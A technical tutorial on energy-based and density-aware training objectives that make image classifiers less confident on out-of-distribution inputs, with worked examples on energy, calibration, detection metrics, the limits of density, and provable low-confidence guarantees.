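# Training classifiers to be uncertain on unlikely inputs: energy-based and density-aware objectives

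## Confidence, energy and density: the background

Energy-based and density-aware objectives train a neural-network classifier to make less certain predictions on inputs that are unlikely given its training data. They keep the usual classification loss and add a term that depends on either a quantity called the energy or an estimate of how likely the input is.

Energy-based and density-aware objectives address a limitation of classifiers, which must spread a total probability of 1 over a fixed list of classes, whatever the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs. The network cannot output "neither" for a photograph of an aeroplane, and if the aeroplane happens to share the features that separate dogs from cats, the network can label it a dog with near certainty. Standard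 training assumes that every future input will come from the distribution that produced the training data, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution, and inputs from a different one, such as selfies uploaded to a food classifier, are out-of-distribution (OOD). Common networks can even become more confident the farther an input lies from the training data.

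### From logits to energy

For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers, the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. Predictive uncertainty is how spread out the probabilities are. It can be measured by one minus the softmax confidence, or by the entropy, $H(x)=-\sum_k p(k\mid x)\log p(k\mid x)$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

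The energy uses the same logits in another way:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

One large logit is enough to make the energy low, and the convention is to read low energy as "familiar input". The name comes from statistical physics, where low-energy states are the probable ones. An energy-based model borrows that rule to define a density, meaning how much probability a distribution places around a given input:

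$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int e^{-E(x)}\,dx$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability equal 1. For images, it is an integral over every possible image, which nobody can compute, but we can compare the densities of two inputs without it. Since $\log p(x)=-E(x)-\log Z$ and $Z$ is the same for all inputs, the input with lower energy has higher density under the model.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that any softmax classifier already contains an energy-based model. If we define a joint density over inputs and labels as $p(x,y)=e^{f_y(x)}/Z$, summing over the labels gives a density $p(x)$ whose energy is exactly the $E(x)$ above. Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ gives back the softmax.

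The reinterpretation uses a freedom that ordinary classification leaves idle. Add the same number $a$ to every logit. In the softmax, a factor $e^a$ appears above and below the line and cancels, so the class probabilities stay as they were. In the energy nothing cancels it, and $E(x)$ becomes $E(x)-a$. Three made-up inputs to a three-class classifier show how far apart the two quantities can drift:

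| Input | Logits | Softmax confidence | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 5 | 0.976 | 0.13 | −10.02 |
| B | 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 0.13 | −5.02 |
| C | 10, 10, 10 | 0.333 | 1.10 | −11.10 |

A and B differ only by a shift of 5. Their predictions are equally confident, but B has a much higher energy. C has the lowest energy of the three, but its prediction is as uncertain as possible. Energy therefore does not determine how confident a prediction is.

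*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real pair much like A and B. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, assigned a confidence of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, though their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The paper also derives that the log of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Two inputs can therefore have nearly the same confidence at quite different energies if the difference in their largest logits offsets the difference in energy.

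The energy of an ordinary classifier is harder to interpret than its formula suggests. Liu and colleagues call it "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs", which is true of the density the logits define. But the usual loss, the cross-entropy $-\log p(y\mid x)$, does not require that density to resemble the one the data came from, because it depends on the logits only through the softmax. Adding the same function $a(x)$ to all the logits can change the energies arbitrarily without changing the loss on any example. If energies are nonetheless lower on familiar inputs, that is a by-product of how networks happen to learn, and only a further training term can make it a requirement.

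### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.9, about 90% should be correct. This is a property of a classifier on a dataset, since a single prediction is simply right or wrong. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions $n_b$ in its bin:

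$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Take 100 invented predictions in three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075. This single number doesn't show that the classifier is slightly underconfident in its lowest bin and overconfident in the others. It also depends on the choice of bins. A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. With two equally common classes, a model that outputs 0.5 for everything is right half the time, so its ECE is zero.

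Good calibration on familiar data implies nothing about calibration on unfamiliar data, because ECE is an average over a sample from one distribution, and regions where that distribution puts no probability contribute nothing to it. Two classifiers that agree on every in-distribution input have the same ECE there, even if everywhere else one outputs uniform probabilities and the other gives one class a probability of 0.999. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes that calibration on one dataset does not carry over to others, least of all to data far from the training distribution.

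Calibration is poorly suited to inputs from classes the model has no label for. Every prediction on these inputs is wrong, so calibrated confidence would be zero, but softmax confidence with $K$ classes cannot fall below $1/K$. The least confident prediction a ten-class classifier can make assigns 0.1 to each class.

### Scoring a detector

Often the task is to flag unfamiliar inputs. A detector gives more familiar inputs higher scores, accepts those that score above a threshold, and flags the rest. The score can be the softmax confidence, an estimated density, or the energy with its sign reversed.

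AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD one. Suppose four in-distribution inputs score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and three OOD inputs score 7, 4 and 2, which gives twelve pairs. The inputs scoring 9 and 8 each outscore all three OOD inputs, the 6 outscores two and the 3 outscores one, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5.

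FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only four in-distribution inputs, the threshold has to accept them all, so it is 3, their lowest score. The OOD inputs scoring 7 and 4 pass, and FPR95 is 67%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring in-distribution inputs. If the lowest had scored 5 instead of 3, FPR95 would have dropped to 33%, while AUROC would have risen only to 0.83.

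Both measures use only the order of the scores, so success at detection is not evidence of calibration. For example, a classifier that gave every familiar input a confidence of 0.999 and every unfamiliar one 0.998 would have an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0, but it would be far too confident on the unfamiliar inputs.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Distributions can change in two main ways. Under semantic shift, new classes appear for which the model has no label. Under covariate shift the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes, with driving examples: a bicycle that the system has never learned to recognise is a semantic shift, and familiar road users at night are a covariate shift. (Usage varies. Some authors, Valdenegro-Toro among them, count new classes under covariate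 shift too.)

No answer is correct for the bicycle, so the classifier should abstain or give a nearly uniform output. But a pedestrian at night does have a correct answer, which the classifier should ideally give, lowering its confidence only as much as its accuracy has fallen. Yang and colleagues note exceptions, such as some medical uses, where a system should reject any input that departs from its training conditions. Outside such cases, an objective that raises uncertainty on all unlikely inputs may harm generalisation, which is Li and colleagues' main worry about training on outliers.

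Being unlikely is also different from coming from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ came from the other distribution are proportional to $p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})/p(x)$, and the density $p(x)$ is only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution centred at 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred at 2, both with variance 1. The points 2 and −2 have the same density under the first distribution, so a density threshold has to treat them alike. Yet the density at 2 is about seven times higher under the second distribution than under the first, while at −2 it is about 400 times lower.

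High density can also be misleading. Grathwohl and colleagues explain that in many dimensions, a point can have high density and still be almost impossible to sample, because the region around it is too small to hold much probability. For example, a high-dimensional normal distribution is densest at its centre, but samples almost never land near it.

Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, about which known class is correct, from OOD uncertainty, about whether the input belongs to the training distribution at all. A photograph of a cat and a dog together has an uncertain label even though it resembles the training data. For the aeroplane that the network classifies as a dog, the network's probabilities show little uncertainty about the label, although the input is unfamiliar. Entropy and softmax confidence measure only label uncertainty. Energy might measure OOD uncertainty, because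 adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, as with input C in the earlier table.

A related distinction divides predictive uncertainty into data uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity and cannot be removed with more data, and model uncertainty, which shrinks as training data accumulate. Model uncertainty seems suited to identifying unfamiliar inputs, but Li and colleagues object that it would vanish with unlimited in-distribution data, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Their objection depends on the data fully determining the network's parameters. A flexible network's outputs could remain undetermined in regions without training data, so the objection seems stronger against simple models than against large ones.

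### The general form of the objectives

Most of the methods fit one template:

$$\min_\theta\;\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\bigl[R_\theta(x')\bigr]$$

The first part is cross-entropy on the labelled training data $D_{\mathrm{in}}$. The second part is a penalty $R$, weighted by $\lambda$, on the network's output for unlikely inputs from some source $q$. Often a matching penalty acts on the training inputs as well.

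Outlier exposure uses the cross-entropy between the prediction and the uniform distribution, $R(x')=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\log p(k\mid x')$, which is smallest when all classes are equally probable. The energy margin loss of Liu and colleagues uses $R(x')=\max(0,\,m_{\mathrm{out}}-E(x'))^2$, which penalises outliers whose energy is below a threshold $m_{\mathrm{out}}$. It also adds $\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\mathrm{in}})^2$, which penalises training inputs whose energy is above a second threshold $m_{\mathrm{in}}$.

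These penalties act on different parts of the logits. Suppose input B from the earlier table is an outlier, with logits 5, 1, 0 and energy −5.02, and $m_{\mathrm{out}}$ is −4. Lowering all three logits by 1.1 raises the energy to −3.92, which removes the energy penalty but leaves the confidence at 0.976. Gradient descent will tend to flatten the prediction as well, because the energy responds most to the largest logit, but the penalty can reach zero without this flattening. Conversely, the logits 10, 10, 10 minimize the outlier exposure penalty even though their energy is −11.10. Some methods keep unfamiliarity separate from the class logits by giving it its own output.

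The harder choice is $q$. One option is to sample from the classifier itself, read as an energy-based model. Maximum-likelihood training then lowers the energy at real inputs and raises it at the model's own samples, following the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\partial E_\theta(x')}{\partial\theta}\right]-\frac{\partial E_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}$$

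The samples usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts from noise and repeats the step $x_{i+1}=x_i-\frac{\alpha}{2}\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i}+\varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise. The method needs no outside data, but it is slow and can make training unstable.

Another option is to collect outliers, typically a large and varied set of images with the known classes removed. This makes training simple, but no collection can cover everything outside the training distribution, and a network may learn to recognise the collected outliers without becoming less certain about other outliers.

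When no suitable collection of outliers exists, a method can generate them. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes some methods that draw synthetic points from low-likelihood regions around the known classes, and others that produce whole images with generative networks.

The remaining approach is to estimate density in feature space, over the activations of a late layer instead of over pixels. Features have far fewer dimensions than images, which makes density easier to estimate, and a method can then lower confidence wherever the density is low without training on outliers. However, the network learns these features to separate its known classes, so it may map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, in which case no density estimate in that space can tell the two apart.

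## What the mathematics guarantees and what it does not

An energy penalty contains no term for predictive uncertainty. It may or may not make a prediction less certain, depending on how the individual logits change when the energy rises.

### How raising the energy flattens a prediction

The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to a logit is the probability of that logit's class:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f_k}\log\sum_j e^{f_j}=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}=p(k\mid x)$$

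The energy is minus the log-sum-exp, so a gradient step that raises the energy lowers each logit in proportion to its class probability, and so the top logit falls most. For example, the logits (4, 0, 0) give probabilities of about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. A step of size 1 subtracts these probabilities from the logits and leaves (3.04, −0.02, −0.02). The energy rises from −4.04 to −3.13, and the softmax confidence falls from 0.965 to 0.914.

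How far the confidence falls depends on the energy at which the penalty stops. If the logits start at (4, 0, 0) and follow the gradient in very small steps, the confidence is still 0.90 when the energy reaches −3 and is 0.55 when it reaches −1. It approaches one third only as the energy grows without limit.

Real training changes the logits indirectly, by changing the weights. In the final layer the logits are $Wh+b$, where $h$ is the feature vector. A gradient step on $W$ and $b$ for a single outlier lowers logit $k$ by an amount proportional to $(\lVert h\rVert^2+1)\,p(k\mid x)$, so the logits move in the same direction as before. Changes to earlier layers alter the features and can move the logits in other proportions. The training images also affect the updates to these weights.

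Outlier exposure provides a yardstick for flattening, because its penalty is smallest exactly when the prediction is uniform. Since $\log p(k\mid x)=f_k(x)+E(x)$, averaging over the classes gives

$$-\frac1K\sum_k\log p(k\mid x)=-E(x)-\bar f(x)$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the mean of the $K$ logits. If the energy rises and the mean logit stays put, the outlier exposure penalty falls by the same amount. If the mean logit drops, some or all of that flattening disappears. In the example, the energy rose by 0.91 and the mean logit fell by 0.33, so the penalty fell by 0.58.

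For small steps along the gradient, the energy rises at the rate $\sum_k p(k\mid x)^2$ and the mean logit falls at the rate $1/K$. The first rate is larger unless the prediction is already uniform, so a small step flattens any non-uniform prediction, as measured by the gap between the negative energy and the mean logit.

### Why the flattening can fail

Nothing forces a network to take that route. It can also raise the energy by lowering all the logits, or by lowering the smaller ones along with the top one. Two of the three predictions below have almost the same energy:

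| Logits | Energy | Mean logit | Outlier exposure penalty | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | −4.04 | 1.33 | 2.70 | 0.965 |
| 2, −8, −8 | −2.00 | −4.67 | 6.67 | 0.9999 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −2.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.333 |

A network that starts with logits (4, 0, 0) and has to reach an energy of −2 could end at (2, −8, −8), where it would be more confident than when it started.

Another problem with the energy margin loss is that it stops penalizing an outlier once the energy rises to the threshold $m_{\mathrm{out}}$. For example, if a ten-class classifier has one logit at 4.9 and the other nine at 0, the energy is −4.96. A threshold of −5 then gives no penalty, even though the confidence is 0.94. With the other logits at 0, the highest confidence that escapes the penalty is $1-(K-1)e^{m_{\mathrm{out}}}$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, this is 0.55 at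 a threshold of −3, 0.94 at −5 and 0.99 at −7.

Those three values are realistic. Liu and colleagues searched over −3, −5 and −7 for one of their thresholds and over values from −15 to −27 for the other. (The paper lists the higher values under $m_{\mathrm{in}}$, but the loss creates a gap only if they belong to the outliers, so the two labels are probably swapped.)

Incomplete training does not fully explain these results. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives what the losses would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, and shows that the energy margin loss would not flatten the class probabilities at all. Any logits can be written as $f_k(x)=\log p(k\mid x)-E(x)$, so such a network's class probabilities and energy can be set independently. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, while the margin penalties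 depend only on the energy.

Let $p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)$ be the probability that $x$ came from the training distribution and not from the source of outliers. For an energy between the two thresholds, the expected penalty at $x$ is proportional to

$$p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)\,(E-m_{\mathrm{in}})^2+\bigl(1-p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)\bigr)(m_{\mathrm{out}}-E)^2$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$E^*(x)=p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)\,m_{\mathrm{in}}+\bigl(1-p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)\bigr)\,m_{\mathrm{out}}$$

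The optimal energy thus moves in a straight line from one threshold to the other as the input becomes less likely to be familiar. The optimal class probabilities are the ones an ordinary classifier would give, $p(y\mid x,\mathrm{in})$. Outlier exposure has a different optimum:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,\mathrm{in})+\frac1K\bigl(1-p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)\bigr)$$

An ordinary ten-class classifier might give a confidence of 0.95 on an input with $p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)=0.1$. Under outlier exposure, the optimal confidence for that input is 0.185. Under the energy margin loss it is still 0.95, and with thresholds of −23 and −5 the energy is −6.8. Only the energy reflects the input's unfamiliarity, so someone who reads only the class probabilities would miss it.

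For detection, the energy method is instead the better of the two. At its optimum, the energy ranks inputs in the same order as $p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)$, which is the best possible ranking if the test outliers resemble the training outliers. Confidence under outlier exposure depends on both how familiar the input is and how ambiguous its class is. An image with $p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)=0.9$ whose best class has a probability of only 0.2 gets a confidence of 0.19, almost the same as the clear-looking but unfamiliar input above.

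These optima may poorly predict how a particular trained network behaves. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that convergence to them can be infinitely slow, and they found that the methods detected outliers about equally well when trained in the same way. Where the training distribution has no probability, $p(y\mid x,\mathrm{in})$ is undefined, so the energy margin loss does not constrain the class probabilities on such inputs. If energy training does flatten predictions there, the network and the optimiser are the cause, because the loss can reach its minimum with or without flat predictions.

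### What ordinary training says about the energy

Adding the same amount to every logit for a given input does not change the cross-entropy, so cross-entropy permits any ranking of inputs by energy, including the reverse of a good one. For example, adding $2E(x)$ to every logit changes the energy from $E(x)$ to $-E(x)$ but leaves every class probability the same, and the AUROC of a detector that scored 0.92 falls to 0.08.

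The claim of Liu and colleagues that energy is aligned with density therefore cannot rest on the training loss. They support it with their identity linking softmax confidence to energy:

$$\log\max_y p(y\mid x)=E(x)+f^{\max}(x)$$

where $f^{\max}$ is the largest logit. They argue that the largest logit tends to be higher on familiar inputs, so it offsets their lower energy and makes softmax confidence a biased guide to density. The algebra is right. It shows that confidence and energy rank inputs differently, but whether either ranking follows the data's density is a question about training.

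The identity also makes the energy easier to interpret. When the confidence is near 1, its logarithm is near 0, so the energy is almost exactly minus the largest logit. For the house number with an energy of −7.11, the largest logit was about 7.10. Among confident predictions, an energy-based detector in effect compares inputs by their largest logit.

This comparison often works. On CIFAR-10, replacing softmax confidence with energy lowered the average FPR95 of Liu and colleagues' classifier from 51% to 33% without any retraining, although on images of textures the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Nothing in the algebra makes energies lower on familiar inputs, so the explanation must lie in how networks learn.

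The gradient partly explains why energy can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A cross-entropy step on a training example with label $y$ raises the logit of $y$ in proportion to $1-p(y\mid x)$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. To first order, this lowers the energy whenever $p(y\mid x)$ is above one half, so training keeps lowering the energy of examples that the network already classifies correctly. Training does not directly lower the energy of unfamiliar inputs, but they may still get low energies if their features resemble those of the training images.

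The same step also leaves the mean logit unchanged, because the increase and the decreases cancel. In the final layer, plain gradient descent on cross-entropy never changes the average of the classes' weight vectors, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, moves that average towards zero. A network trained this way therefore shifts all its logits together very little. If the mean logit is nearly constant, the energy adds no information to the full list of class probabilities. It can still separate inputs that softmax confidence cannot, because it responds to the relative sizes of the very small probabilities, which can differ greatly between two predictions with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99.

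Training the classifier by maximum likelihood as a joint model of inputs and labels, as Grathwohl and colleagues do, removes the freedom in principle. With exact samples, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the energy would equal minus the log density of the data, up to a constant. However, the class probabilities would be the same as those of a perfect ordinary classifier, and so no less certain on unlikely inputs, because the joint density $p(x,y)$ splits into $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ and each factor has its own optimum. Any improvement in calibration must therefore come from how density training changes an imperfect network.

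### Far from the training data

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of linear layers and ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this structure to prove that the confidence of such a network approaches 1 along almost every ray.

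The proof uses the ray of points $\alpha x$, where $x$ is a fixed input and $\alpha$ grows. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region, logit $k$ equals $\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k$ for some fixed vector $v_k$ and constant $a_k$. The difference between the logit of the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ and every other logit grows at a constant rate, so that class's softmax probability tends to 1.

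The theorem requires that no two classes share the same vector $v_k$ within a region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to calibrate a classifier, only moves the overconfidence farther from the training data. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because the classifier has high confidence on these distant inputs.

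The same argument applies to energy. Far along the ray, the energy is close to $-\alpha\max_k v_k\cdot x$, so it falls without limit whenever at least one logit keeps rising. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the two classes have logits $3x$ and $-3x$. At $x=1$ the energy is about −3 and the confidence is 0.998. At $x=10$ the energy is about −30 and the confidence is indistinguishable from 1. If we read the model as a density, $x=10$ is about 500 billion times as likely as $x=1$, wherever the training data were. But the model doesn't define a density, because $e^{3x}+e^{-3x}$ has an infinite integral and no constant $Z$ can normalise it. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) saw the unnormalised density grow this way in trained models that gave cross-entropy a high weight.

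An ordinary ReLU network can, however, have high energy far from its data, even though outside the theorem's exceptions it cannot have low confidence there. For example, the network can subtract $5|x|$ from both logits, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The energy is then about 2 at $x=1$ and 20 at $x=10$, so it rises with distance, as it should, and $e^{-E}$ has a finite integral. The confidence does not change. A training term that acts on energy alone can therefore fully meet its objective without reducing the overconfidence.

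The theorem is about unlimited distances, but pixel values are bounded, so a ray leaves the set of possible images after a finite distance, perhaps long before it reaches its last region. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly apply to images. The theorem shows that the architecture has no built-in tendency towards uncertainty, but it does not predict how confident a given classifier will be on a given photograph.

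Other architectures behave better. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$ centred on the training points $x_l$. Far from all of them every bump fades, every logit tends to 0 and the prediction becomes uniform. Hein and colleagues put a distance on this. Let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

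$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma=1$, $A=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough. Hein and colleagues described finding a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

A Bayesian treatment partly solves this by replacing the single setting of the weights with a probability distribution over settings and averaging the predictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that an approximate Gaussian distribution over the weights stops the confidence from becoming arbitrarily high, and that a version that needs little computation is enough. Later that year, they pointed out in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that the resulting predictions can still be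 too confident.

With two classes, the averaged confidence depends roughly on the mean of the logit difference divided by its standard deviation. The mean grows in proportion to distance. In a network with finitely many features, the variance grows as the square of the distance, so the standard deviation also grows in proportion to distance and the confidence levels off, possibly at a high value. The extension adds infinitely many ReLU features, whose variance grows as the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, and the prediction approaches uniform.

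### Density and the odds of being out-of-distribution

Even if an objective overcame these difficulties and raised uncertainty exactly where the training density is low, it could still raise uncertainty on the wrong inputs. The odds that an input is OOD are proportional to the ratio $p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})/p(x)$. In Li and colleagues' example of two normal distributions, this ratio can differ enormously between two points with the same $p(x)$.

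Using the density alone amounts to assuming that the numerator, $p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})$, is the same for every $x$. Under that assumption, the ratio depends only on $p(x)$, and a density threshold is the best possible test. Bitterwolf and colleagues state that ranking inputs by their true density is equivalent to ranking them by an ideal discriminator between training data and uniform noise. Almost every image drawn from uniform noise looks like television static. A discriminator can separate photographs of ten kinds of object from static without learning to separate them from photographs of an eleventh kind, and Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that density alone is a poor score for images.

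"Uniform" also depends on how one writes the input down. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the formula for a change of variables. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses the input $x$, the density at the new point is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

so density falls where $f$ stretches the space and rises where $f$ compresses it. Take a positive quantity $x$ with density $e^{-x}$. The value 0.1 has a density of 0.90 and the value 1 a density of 0.37, which makes 1 the less likely value. Now record the logarithm of $x$ instead. The density becomes $xe^{-x}$, which is 0.09 at the first value and 0.37 at the second, and the order is reversed. The inputs and their probabilities are the same as before, and only the units have changed.

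Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a continuous and invertible re-expression of the data can give every point any density one chooses, as long as the chosen values stay above some positive minimum. They also prove that the densities of individual points can still change when the overall distribution is fixed in advance, say as a standard normal. In two or more dimensions, a re-expression can leave the whole distribution unchanged and still swap the densities of any two chosen points, such as a familiar input and an anomaly.

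They illustrate the problem with an image made of random pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, a few are white, and even fewer are one particular dark grey. The white pixels are about a thousand times rarer than the black ones, but the shades of black occupy a thousand times as much of the colour space, so the two densities are equal. As a result, a test that uses the exact density has to pass the white pixels, even though anyone would pick them out. It can flag the dark grey ones, which nobody would notice.

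The practical lesson is weaker than the theorem, because density can work in well-chosen coordinates, though choosing them well relies on knowledge about the anomalies that the density does not supply. One objection to the theorem's relevance is that nobody chooses coordinates to mislead a detector, and that pixel values are a natural choice and learned features may be a better one. Le Lan and Dinh reply that camera makers and image processing have already shaped pixel values for other purposes. Their construction also works on features that contain only relevant information.

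A ratio of densities avoids the problem because the stretching factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. However, the ratio requires specifying a distribution for the unfamiliar inputs. Training on collected outliers does this implicitly, through the choice of which outliers to collect.

A separate problem is that a distribution can have its highest density at inputs it almost never produces. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) bases a test on this. The typical set of a distribution contains the inputs whose $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average, the entropy of the distribution. For a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, these inputs lie near a shell at distance $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the centre. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so the shell would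 be about $55\sigma$ from the centre, and the density at the centre would be $e^{1536}$ times the density on the shell. If the centre is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, although the model will practically never generate it.

Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flag a batch of inputs if its average $-\log p(x)$ is too far from the entropy in either direction. An energy threshold, by contrast, accepts everything below it, including the plain grey image. But the two-sided test cannot reject a different distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's, and typicality depends on the choice of coordinates, just as density does. Le Lan and Dinh show that one can re-express the data so that the density is constant, and then every input passes.

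### Guarantees of low confidence

Some methods do guarantee uncertainty far from the data, and they do it by changing how the classifier computes its final probabilities. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine an ordinary classifier with two density estimates, one for the training data and one for a collection of outliers:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{\hat p(y\mid x,\mathrm{in})\,\hat p(x\mid\mathrm{in})+\frac{\lambda}{K}\,\hat p(x\mid\mathrm{out})}{\hat p(x\mid\mathrm{in})+\lambda\,\hat p(x\mid\mathrm{out})}$$

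Here $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs. Where the outlier density dominates, the prediction is close to uniform, however confident the network is. The formula adds the same amount to every class, so it changes the confidence and never the predicted class. It also implies the bound

$$\hat p(y\mid x)\le\frac1K\left(1+\frac{K-1}{\lambda}\,\frac{\hat p(x\mid\mathrm{in})}{\hat p(x\mid\mathrm{out})}\right)$$

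and the guarantee reduces to showing that the ratio of the two densities vanishes at a distance. For most generative networks nobody can show this. Meinke and Hein use mixtures of Gaussian bumps, and they require every bump in the outlier mixture to be wider than every bump in the training mixture. The narrower bumps fade faster, so the ratio tends to zero in every direction.

Their theorem states how far is far enough. For any $\varepsilon>0$, no class probability exceeds $(1+\varepsilon)/K$ if the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point $x_{i}$ is at least

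$$d(x_i,\mu)+d(\mu,\nu)\left[\frac2\Delta+\frac1{\sqrt\Delta}\right]+\frac{\theta}{\sqrt\Delta}\sqrt{\log\left(\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon\lambda}\,\frac{\sum_k\alpha_k}{\beta}\right)},\qquad\Delta=\frac{\theta^2}{\sigma^2}-1$$

In this expression, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and width of the training bump nearest to $x$, with distance measured relative to each bump's width. $\nu$, $\theta$ and $\beta$ are the centre, width and height of the outlier bump that contributes least at $x$, and the $\alpha_k$ are the heights of the training bumps. The required distance grows without limit as the two widths become equal, and during training Meinke and Hein keep the outlier bumps at least twice as wide as the training bumps. The theorem makes no assumption about the network, so it holds even for a ReLU network with the overconfidence described above.

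The required distance can be large. Suppose each mixture is a single Gaussian, both with the same centre, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, with $\theta=2\sigma$ and $\lambda=1$. Samples from the training Gaussian lie about $55\sigma$ from the centre, and the two densities are equal at about $75\sigma$. At smaller distances the formula hardly lowers the network's confidence, so an unfamiliar photograph at $60\sigma$ gets essentially no protection. The later paper *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) confirms that the method gives no guarantee close to the training data, because Gaussian mixtures are too simple a model of images.

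A corollary limits the confidence over a whole ball around a chosen point. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each in which their classifier's confidence stays below 1.1 times the uniform value. They then searched those balls for images that would fool other methods. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure, every ball contained an image on which the network's confidence exceeded its median confidence on familiar images. The search never succeeded against Meinke and Hein's classifier, as the corollary guarantees.

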